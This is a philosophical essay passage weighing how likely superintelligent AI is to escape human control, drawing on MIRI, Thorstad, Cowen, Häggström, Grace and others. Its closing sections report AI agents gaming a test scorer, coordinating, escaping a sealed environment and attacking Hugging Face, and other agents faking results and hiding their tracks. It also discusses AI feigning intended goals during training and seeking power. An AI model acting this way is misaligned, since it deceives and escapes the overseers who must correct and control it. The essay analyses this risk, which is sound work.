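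The same reader said that even a 1% chance would not make AI safety a good cause. The reader argued that the risk isn't neglected, because companies, universities and governments already take it seriously, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell answered that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. The objection matters to anyone deciding where to donate, but it doesn't make the risk any less serious, just as an illness can be serious even if many doctors are studying it and none has found a treatment.

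### How much risk is serious?

People use "serious risk" for claims of very different strength. The table lists four, each conditional on someone building the agents.

| What "serious" might mean | What someone needs to support it |
|---|---|
| Danger cannot be ruled out. | A coherent account of how things could go wrong, and no proof that they won't. |
| The chance of losing control is at least 1%. | A reason to single out this outcome from the many others that people can imagine. |
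| The chance is at least 10%. | Specific reasons to expect that safeguards could fail, strong enough to outweigh the reasons to trust them. |
| The chance is more than anyone should accept. | A probability, and a judgement about what people stand to lose and gain. |

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* needs only two premises to show that danger can't be ruled out: AI is likely to change life on earth faster than anything since our species began, and rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful parties want different things. It concludes only that the change might turn out very badly for humans, and makes no claim about how likely this is. Nearly every large undertaking might turn out very badly, so hardly anyone would deny this conclusion, but it also can't settle much.

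Even a probability estimate of 1% also needs support. David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticizes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone who lacks good evidence for a dramatic claim about the future says that it must have at least a 1% chance, and that the stakes are high enough for that chance to matter. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent dramatic claims. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such claims must have tiny probabilities because they contradict each other.

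Thorstad's main target is the hypothesis that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period and will be very safe afterwards. Chappell had argued that this hypothesis deserves some credence, and replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, for readers who already found the hypothesis about that likely. But Thorstad's general point is sound, and it applies to superintelligence. The weak reading can meet it because several of the largest companies are trying to build more capable agents, while nobody is building the carol machine, and because nobody has a reliable way to check what such agents would aim at. Anyone who puts the risk below 1% must be more than 99% confident that humans would keep control of the first systems of their kind.

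Putting the risk below 10% is easier to defend, because it only requires being a little over 90% confident that things will go well. Engineers have a long record of finding and fixing faults in new technologies, and they would have strong reasons to do so here. Someone who argues for at least 10% has to explain why this record is a poor guide. For example, a capable system might behave well during tests and badly later. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, finds no reason to be more than 90% confident that AI will advance at a survivable pace. It also includes the objection that this argument merely appeals to uncertainty, and that a doomsday would require several further assumptions.

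The risk could be more than anyone should accept even if its probability is low, because the harm would be so large. A 1% chance of human extinction is much more worrying than a 10% chance of rain, because with about eight billion people alive it means an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Emergency doctors likewise keep many patients with chest pain in hospital who turn out to be well, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be so much worse. The possible gains matter too. Someone who thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases may accept a risk that Ruth would not, although a person who risks everybody's life owes the others more justification than the walker owes for risking her own.

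These claims are all much weaker than the strong reading. A commenter on *Four Mindset Disagreements Behind Existential Risk* separates people who think the risk is "medium-sized" from those who think it is "extremely high". Ruth, who puts the risk at 15%, can assert everything in the table and still think the risk is medium-sized.

### A 10% credence and a 10% minimum

Somebody can say "My credence in catastrophe is 10%" without claiming to be confident of anything, though this sounds similar to "I am very confident that our evidence doesn't justify a credence below 10%".

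A credence of 10% can come from great uncertainty about the evidence itself. Suppose Nadia was at the lecture too. She can't decide between two assessments of the evidence, one supporting a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other a 20% chance. If she gives them equal weight, her credence in catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10.

But she is only 50% confident that the evidence supports 10% or more. She would be wrong to call the danger obvious, because she thinks it quite possible that a better look at the evidence would show almost no danger.

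Ruth is 99% confident that the evidence supports a chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. If her credence in catastrophe is the average of the values she thinks the evidence might support, it must be at least 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, or about 10%. Nadia's credence is 10%, but that doesn't imply that she shares Ruth's confidence about what the evidence supports.

People who call the danger "obvious" can most reasonably mean Ruth's claim about the evidence. Nobody can inspect a future catastrophe, but people can ask whether anyone today has a tested way of checking a system's goals, or any experience of controlling something more capable than themselves. Someone might be almost certain of the answers and draw a firm conclusion about how much confidence in safety those answers justify.

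Such certainty should weaken as the minimum rises. Anyone who thinks the evidence supports at least 10% must also think it supports at least 1%, so they can never be less sure of the 1% minimum. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Her conclusion is easily compatible with a minimum of 1%, but it gives less support to the claim that a minimum of 10% is obvious. If Ruth means at least 10% by "serious", she may have to lower her 99%.

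### Does ignorance favour safety?

Another objection is that the evidence doesn't support any number. If we don't know what superintelligence would do, we have no grounds for saying that the chance of disaster is at least 10%, or that it is lower. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues similarly in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuels knew what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He too mentions "playing with fire", but he draws the opposite lesson from Carlsmith's, because people couldn't predict the effects of fire and it was still good that they used it.

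Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He suspects that arguing about the future makes people gloomy because destruction is much easier to describe than all the ways things might work out. He says existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future we might imagine.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) answered with a parody in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. MR is Cowen's blog *Marginal Revolution*, which first published the essay. The fallacy is to argue that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks what we should think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

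Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers three candidates. One is that disaster is unlikely because things that kill all of humanity are rare. But the rate depends on what one counts, and that choice needs an argument. People have made something like a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none of them wiped us out, which suggests a rate of about 0%. By Alexander's count, though, early humans gave way to a more intelligent successor species about a dozen times, and the successor always wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

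Alexander also rejects the argument that disaster has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possibilities. He replies that the possibilities on such a list are not equally likely or equally specific. Aliens might want to study us, or their religion might require them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, but it would be silly to give both the same probability. Finally, he compares the rule that unproven dangers count as zero to the reasoning of doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

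All three replies seem right, but Alexander also claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same fault that he found in the list of a hundred possibilities. If the question is whether humans will keep control of a superintelligence, total uncertainty gives a 50% chance that they won't. If the question is whether they will keep control, lose it and survive, or die out, an even split gives a 67% chance that they lose it. The probability depends on how the outcomes are divided, even though the facts about AI are the same, so ignorance alone doesn't establish either a high or a low probability of disaster. Alexander doesn't use the rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question a lot.

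Cowen's position is also more reasonable than the parody of it. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He asks whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway. This is an argument about what to do, and someone could accept it and still think that AI is dangerous.

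Cowen's agnosticism is a better objection to detailed predictions than to the weak reading, because humans could lose control in a great many ways. If there were a hundred possible scenarios, each with a 1% chance, and humans lost control in fifteen of them, each scenario would be unlikely, as Cowen says, but the chance of losing control would be 15%, which is Ruth's number. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* points out that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic, which undermines Omar's estimate of 98% more than Ruth's.

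A thorough agnostic may still refuse to give a number, or may give only a wide range, such as 0.1% to 60%. They can't say whether the chance is above or below 10%, and the walker on the edge of the gorge wouldn't cross given a range like that. For this agnostic, the weak reading amounts to a claim that nobody has the evidence needed to treat building superintelligence as safe.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar position in their 2026 paper on the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is their reply to the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if we can't currently conceive of one. They say that none of the disasters they describe is "a foregone conclusion", but they think it would be foolish,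 given the stakes, to ignore the concerns, "even if one thinks they are probably unfounded".

In the same paper, Rendall and colleagues say much more confidently that expecting humans to keep control of a superintelligence determined to thwart them is like imagining that small children could control an adult. Omar would agree, and Ruth could too, because the comparison assumes that the system is already determined to thwart us. Suppose she is 99% sure that humans would lose such a contest, thinks there is a 15% chance of it happening, and sees no other way of losing control. Her credence in disaster is then 0.99 × 0.15, or about 15%. To reach Omar's 98%, she would have to be about 99% sure that the contest would take place.

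## The strong reading: loss of control is near-certain unless alignment is solved

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the strong reading, shares Omar's near-certainty. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he explained that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that if people built a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", everyone on earth would die, and he called this "the obvious thing that would happen."

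Yudkowsky goes further than Ruth, who calls only the risk obvious. He thinks disaster is the obvious outcome unless people first gain the necessary precision, preparation and new scientific insights. With those, he says, they could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but he guesses that getting there could take thirty years or more. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that if we actually do this, "we are all going to die", which sounds like a bolder claim because it leaves out the condition.

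The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also leaves out a condition of their thesis, which is about AI built with anything like current techniques. *The Problem*, an essay published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the condition. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, Soares is its president, and both reviewed the essay.

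The essay also gives a number. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. This figure already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, so their credence in extinction if somebody does build it must be at least as high. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that somebody will build it without such a response, and they ignore other causes of extinction. Their credence in extinction, given that somebody builds it, must then be above

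0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.95.

That is close to Omar's 98%. Two other scientists whom MIRI quotes as sharing its alarm are less certain, and Ruth could agree with either of them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within twenty years, and later said he thought the risk was more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe between 10% and 90%.

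Soares thinks people who share his fears should say so bluntly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he criticizes the drafters of a failed California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. If people really believed everyone was going to die, he asks, why would they propose a law about annual reports? But he also recommends calling AI "an obvious serious threat", and Ruth could say that sincerely at 15%.

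According to Bloomberg Law's *The AI Doomers Are Losing the Argument*, Soares defines safety as a less than 50% chance that a billion people will die. Ruth's 15% would count as safe by that definition, though she considers it far too dangerous. Soares can set such a low standard because he thinks we are nowhere near meeting it.

### Three ways for alignment to be unsolved

Anyone who holds the strong reading has to say what "unless alignment is solved" means. It could refer to the goals a system has, to what scientists know, or to the methods developers use. MIRI's essay uses all three senses. It warns against building a superintelligence that "has the wrong goals", expresses hope for a theory that would predict from a system's training how it will behave once it has real power, and makes its main forecast about current methods. The table shows how the strong reading depends on which sense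 is meant.

| What "alignment isn't solved" means | What the strong reading then claims | What someone might doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system in fact has goals that lead it to take control. | A superintelligence that tries to take control will almost certainly succeed. | Whether people could stop it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. |
| Nobody has a tested theory that ensures alignment. | If people build a superintelligence without such a theory, they will almost certainly lose control. | Whether developers could get the goals right by trial and error, or by luck. |
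| Developers have only today's methods. | If they build a superintelligence with those methods, humans will almost certainly lose control. | Whether today's methods produce goals that lead a system to take control. |

In the first sense, the claim is close to true by definition. A superintelligence would plan and persuade better than people do, and we have assumed that it wants control. It might still lack the equipment or allies to succeed, but most people will grant the claim after a moment's thought. The claim depends, however, on a narrow meaning of "unaligned". A system that flatters its users when its makers want honest answers is also unaligned, but nobody would infer from this that it will try to take control.

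In the other two senses, the strong reading is a forecast. A system could have good goals even if nobody had a theory that ensured them. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Anyone who thinks superintelligence will be different needs an argument about how training shapes goals and why tests would miss bad goals. MIRI offers such an argument, but its premises are much easier to dispute than the first claim.

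People can easily let the first claim make the forecasts seem more certain than they are. They might reason that an unaligned superintelligence would take control, that nobody has solved alignment, and that a superintelligence would therefore take control. The same reasoning about the walker's footbridge shows the mistake:

1. A bridge that can't hold the walker will drop her.
2. Nobody has shown that this bridge can hold her.
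3. So this bridge will drop her.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a bridge can be sound before anyone has shown that it is. Yudkowsky writes in TIME that if we held the field of AI to the engineering standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, we would shut it down tomorrow. He may well be right, but engineers can close a bridge without predicting that it will fall, so his comparison supports Ruth's position as well as his own.

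MIRI's essay avoids this mistake by arguing separately that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal and that developers are very likely to give it the wrong goals. A reader can therefore accept the first claim and put the second at 50%, which would bring the chance of disaster down to about 50% as well. Confusion is more likely in conversation, where "unaligned" and "we haven't solved alignment" sound like the same thing.

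The two forecasts also have problems. MIRI says researchers can test a theory of alignment only once in the conditions that matter, when a system much smarter than people has a real chance to take over. If "tested" means tested in those conditions, nobody could solve alignment before building the first superintelligence. The strong reading would then mean that humans will almost certainly lose control whenever they build one, however carefully they prepare. Yudkowsky denies this when he says survival is possible in principle. So a tested theory must be one that has done well on weaker systems and that scientists have good reason to trust on stronger ones, though people will disagree about how good that reason has to be.

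"Today's methods" is vague in a different way. Developers change their methods every year, so a forecast about the methods of 2025 might be correct and still not apply to the first superintelligence. MIRI covers some of these changes by saying "anything like" current methods, but it is unclear how many. Suppose developers build a superintelligence in 2032 and it turns out well. If MIRI could then reply that the methods of 2032 were not really like those of 2025, no good outcome could refute its forecast, because "today's methods" would just mean "methods that fail". To avoid this, anyone making the forecast has to say beforehand which improvements would count as new methods.

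### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Philosophers have also argued about whether the word "intelligence" changes its meaning in the middle of the case for AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
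3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is true of general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. This difference in meaning would make the argument invalid.

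Müller and Cannon use programs that play board games to illustrate the problem. A program can be far better than any human at Go and still be harmless, because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. People often step back like this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

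Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines asking a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result, and it will nearly always find that keeping its present goal produces more. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the machine changed its goal, and promise a huge number of them if it did.

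Häggström also distinguishes two meanings of "accessible", the word Müller and Cannon use for thoughts the machine can have. A thought may be accessible in the sense that the machine can consider it, or in the sense that the machine can conclude it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether killing people is wrong, but it might not conclude that killing is wrong. He points out that greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Even if the machine worked out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, it might not care, because its goal is to win at Go.

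He concedes that his reply fails if three disputed views in moral philosophy are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits that assuming a machine has a fixed final goal is somewhat circular, since the Tall Order implies that the machine wouldn't keep such a goal. He doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if it were true, it might not save us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the correct morality would require turning all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure. That would include the matter in our bodies, since human brains are not very efficient at feeling pleasure.

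Häggström seems right about ethics, but his paperclip machine is less convincing as a picture of a real system. People often don't know what their final goals are, and he treats this as a human confusion that a superintelligence would not share. Yet developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so these systems may be just as confused about their goals. A confused system might revise its goals after thinking about them, as Müller and Cannon expect, but the new goals would not necessarily be better for us.

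Even if Häggström is completely right in this dispute, he has not established the strong reading. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence *can* have bad goals, and that is enough to support a conclusion about risk. Häggström says that the conclusion is about probability, and he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the thesis as a bare theoretical possibility and then using it to suggest that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation, as members of a social species usually do. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will be moral, but we can't infer from it how many of the systems developers might build would be hostile.

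The standard argument can work despite the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found, because Häggström can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout and still reach the argument's modest conclusion. This is harder to do with "solved alignment". If someone uses the first sense throughout, they get only the nearly trivial claim that a superintelligence that tries to take control will succeed. Any claim about what will happen when developers build one is a forecast that needs its own evidence.

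### Extinction and disempowerment

The strong reading is a prediction of loss of control, which differs from Yudkowsky and MIRI's prediction that everyone will die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on and even prosper but can no longer influence where civilization is going. It separates both from a catastrophe that people recover from, and argues that each outcome needs its own explanation.

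A recoverable failure is the easiest to explain. One of MIRI's examples is a widespread slowdown of the internet because large numbers of AI systems are stuck in loops with each other. This requires a fault and safeguards that fail to catch it. Engineers could then switch the systems off, and MIRI wants governments to prepare the means to do so. Explaining disempowerment requires showing why people couldn't switch the systems off or take back the decisions they had handed over. Even without an attack or sudden disaster, governments and companies might delegate one decision after another to AI until nobody could run things without it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep the ability to change their minds.

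Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why no group anywhere would survive, since people live all over the world in very different conditions and some might adapt to almost anything. MIRI gives three reasons. A superintelligence could use the air, water and land that people need; it might want to remove humans because they could build a rival to it; or its industry might produce so much heat and waste that nobody could live on Earth.

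All three reasons assume that the system cares about people very little or not at all. If it cared slightly, it might give up a little to spare some of them. MIRI compares humans to horses after the invention of the car, when people turned surplus horses into glue and the rest survived only through sentimental attachment. This comparison is better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction, because millions of horses are still alive but have almost no say in what happens to them.

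*Levels of Doom* similarly argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still show that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable, even if AI systems cared just enough about humanity to preserve it in some form. An objection that shows only that some people would survive therefore leaves much of the argument unanswered, at least for anyone who thinks permanent disempowerment is about as bad as extinction. Not everyone thinks so, since some people already feel they have no power over the future and are fairly content.

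Suppose Omar is 98% sure that humans would lose control, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the system would then leave no one alive. His credence in extinction is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. MIRI's leaders put extinction at 90% or more, which leaves at most 10% for all the futures in which anyone survives, including those in which AI systems are in charge. Omar can therefore accept the strong reading and still reject their figure as much too high.

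### Who holds which reading

The strong reading is conditional, so it differs from the weak one in more than probability. It covers only what happens if people build superintelligence before they solve alignment. Someone who is sure they won't do that can accept the strong reading and reject the weak one.

Suppose Greta agrees with Omar that losing control would be 98% likely in that case. She also thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that it will arise, because she expects companies to solve alignment first. The chance of losing control in this way is then

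0.001 × 0.98 ≈ 0.001.

Greta can accept the strong reading and still deny that building superintelligence is a serious risk, but only if she takes "goals we are unsure of" to describe the present and expects researchers to remove the uncertainty before anyone builds the system. If developers were still unsure of the system's goals when they switched it on, they would have no tested theory of alignment. If "solved" means having such a theory, alignment would then be unsolved, and under the strong reading Greta would have to expect disaster.

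Greta also needs to believe that solving alignment would be enough, which the strong reading doesn't claim. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger comes from the power superintelligence will give people and from how much easier dangerous technologies will become to build. A perfectly aligned system might do exactly what its makers want, and they might want a terrible weapon. So she could be right that researchers will solve alignment in time and still be wrong about the risk.

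The two readings allow four combinations. The table names people who hold each combination, or come closest to it.

| | Accepts the strong reading | Rejects the strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the weak reading** | Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI; Omar | Carlsmith and, probably, Häggström; Ruth |
| **Rejects the weak reading** | Closest: Müller and Cannon; Greta, who is invented, fits exactly | Closest: Gyges |

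The top row is the easiest to fill. Carlsmith, like Ruth, calls for caution without expecting a catastrophe. Häggström's 10% is the chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years, including the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. He could give that figure and still hold the strong reading if he thought there was only about a 10% chance that people would build one before solving alignment, but nothing in his reply suggests that he thinks so.

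Müller and Cannon fit only approximately in the bottom left. They accept that a superintelligence would be out of human control, whether or not anyone has solved alignment, but they find no sound argument that this threatens our existence. They mention the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has high hopes for the time after machines overtake us. Greta's position differs from both because she thinks humans will stay in control. Müller and Cannon also warn that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating, so they don't firmly reject the weak reading.

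The last cell is for people who think AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary dangers. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the blogger SE Gyges denies that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges calls AI "roughly a normal science like physics or biology" and thinks it is dangerous in the same way as those fields, "but perhaps more so". Ruth might reply that Gyges has already conceded a serious risk, since physics led to nuclear weapons and biologists can make viruses more dangerous.

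## What must be added to get from serious risk to near-certainty

Ruth and Omar both think that nobody can check what a superintelligence would aim at, and that this makes building one dangerous. To get from her 15% to his 98%, Omar needs four more premises about what would happen if people built a superintelligence with roughly today's methods:

1. Training will not give the system the goals its makers intend.
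2. Almost all the goals it might have instead conflict with human survival or control.
3. The system can win a conflict with humans.
4. No warning or correction will come in time.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so Omar's credence in disaster by this route is the product of his four credences. If he gave each premise 0.95, he would get 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, which is far above Ruth's figure but not near-certainty. To reach 0.98, he needs about 0.995 for each, which leaves room for almost no doubt about any of them.

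Yudkowsky and Soares defend all four of Omar's premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) finds the book vivid but says it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first question covers Omar's first two premises, and the other two match his third and fourth.

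### The goals that training produces

Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers over months until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted".

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might instead care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Most likely it would have a mixture of such drives. Any of them would get the barn painted during training, so we can't tell from good results there which ones the system has. A much more capable version might satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to humans, who ended up craving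 ice cream although evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced.

The comparison with evolution has drawn the most criticism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a neural network, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. They think this is much more like human learning, where people largely get what they train for. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer, but readers can judge this argument without trusting them. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could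 pause it, check its progress and devise new tests.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answers similar criticisms from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He says the barn example doesn't depend on evolution, because training can reinforce any feature of a successful attempt, including features nobody wanted. He agrees that human foresight is an important advantage but doubts that it will be enough, because developers will fail to anticipate some technologies, just as evolution didn't prepare our ancestors for contraception. For example, almost nothing in an AI's training would bear on how to treat a person who had become a computer program and altered themselves to want only accounting work. He also warns that a system trained on human approval learns to say what people want to hear, so slaveholders who trained an AI this way would get one that argued for slavery.

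Harms gives good reasons to doubt that training will produce exactly the intended goals. If Omar's first premise means only that, it is very likely true but not very alarming, since parents rarely raise children who share all their values. The premise is more alarming but much less certain if it means that the goals will be badly wrong, because the child who learns to condemn moneylending shows that training can pass on a value fairly well. Omar can make the premise almost certain by taking it in the weaker sense, but for his second premise he then has to show that even small errors are deadly.

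Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book offers almost no experimental evidence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train these systems to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence of their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. But we have a lifetime's experience of coworkers and are coworkers ourselves, whereas we have known AI systems like these for only a few years, so some extra suspicion is reasonable.

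The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is better evidence than friendly conversation. OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems, with some safeguards reduced to measure what the agents could do, and they got out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

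Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had started out trying to cheat on the test. Many believed their tasks were impossible, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) confirms that some were. So they looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept false solutions, and the attack was part of that research.

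The incident supports Omar's first premise, since OpenAI didn't intend its agents to do this. One commentator, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), calls it "exactly what has been predicted". However, Barnett and colleagues had written nine months earlier that "reward hacking", which means getting the reward without doing the task properly, was one of the most plausible risks from future AI. The agents were trying to get a better score, which is close to what training rewards and hardly an alien purpose. Their behaviour is strong evidence for the weak reading, because it shows that capable agents can do serious harm while pursuing a goal nobody meant them to have. It supports the strong reading much less, because it doesn't show what goals a superintelligence would have or whether those goals would threaten everyone.

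The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The METR report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or trying to cover their tracks. This count doesn't give a rate, because the agents may have completed thousands or millions of tasks without trouble. The incidents support the weak reading by showing that such behavior isn't limited to one company, but they don't show that training nearly always fails.

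### From wrong goals to deadly ones

If training gives a superintelligence the wrong goals, Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly all such goals to be lethal. Their argument, which Bostrom and others made well known, is that a system is more likely to achieve any goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes that goal. Humans compete for resources and might interfere, so they would be in its way.

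Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds three claims in this reasoning that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

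Goal Realization is easy to accept, but Omar's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent with several goals doesn't always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. In 2015, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published a model in which the universe consists of separate regions. A superintelligent agent assigns a value to the state of each region. At each step, it chooses how much of its resources to use in each region, aiming to make the total value as large as possible. The agent loses no value by draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources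 would gain it more value elsewhere.

The danger to humans depends on how much the agent cares about the region where they live. In a simplified version, it takes their resources whenever

G > w × L,

where G is what it gains by using the resources elsewhere, L is the harm to humans, and w is the weight it gives that harm. If w is zero, any gain at all is enough. If w is greater than zero, the result depends on the sizes of G and L. The mathematics shows what an indifferent agent would do, but it can't show that training will produce an indifferent agent. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about several such theorems, which consider agents with little or no moral motivation and assume almost nothing about the people who design them. He thinks these theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

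Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI's values wouldn't have to match ours exactly. People's values differ even after long reflection, and most of us wouldn't call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. A range of values would therefore be acceptable, and a system trained on enough human examples might land within it. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile, because under values that left out our dislike of boredom, the best possible future might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, but programs that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Similarly, a system that learned human values from millions of examples would be less likely to miss boredom than a person writing a list of them.

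She also doubts that wrong goals must be ambitious ones. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game won't spend that time raising money to invest in better chess. An AI could try to make Walmart as profitable as possible by planning and forecasting as a good manager does, without looking for a way to control everyone's brain.

Grace herself gives one of the best replies. A system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the goals its makers want, and in that case its real goals could be almost anything. Harms adds that AI systems fail more of their training tasks when they run short of time or computing power, so they may learn to want resources for their own sake. He expects companies to push for agents that are as effective as possible, and he thinks that effectiveness will turn into ambition. He also points out that one power-hungry system might be enough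 to cause a disaster, even if nearly all the others were aligned. If there were 20 superintelligences, each with an independent 10% chance of having dangerous goals, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This is a serious problem for anyone who feels safe on the grounds that most AI systems will probably be friendly. But friendly systems could help stop the dangerous ones, and systems trained by similar methods are unlikely to be independent.

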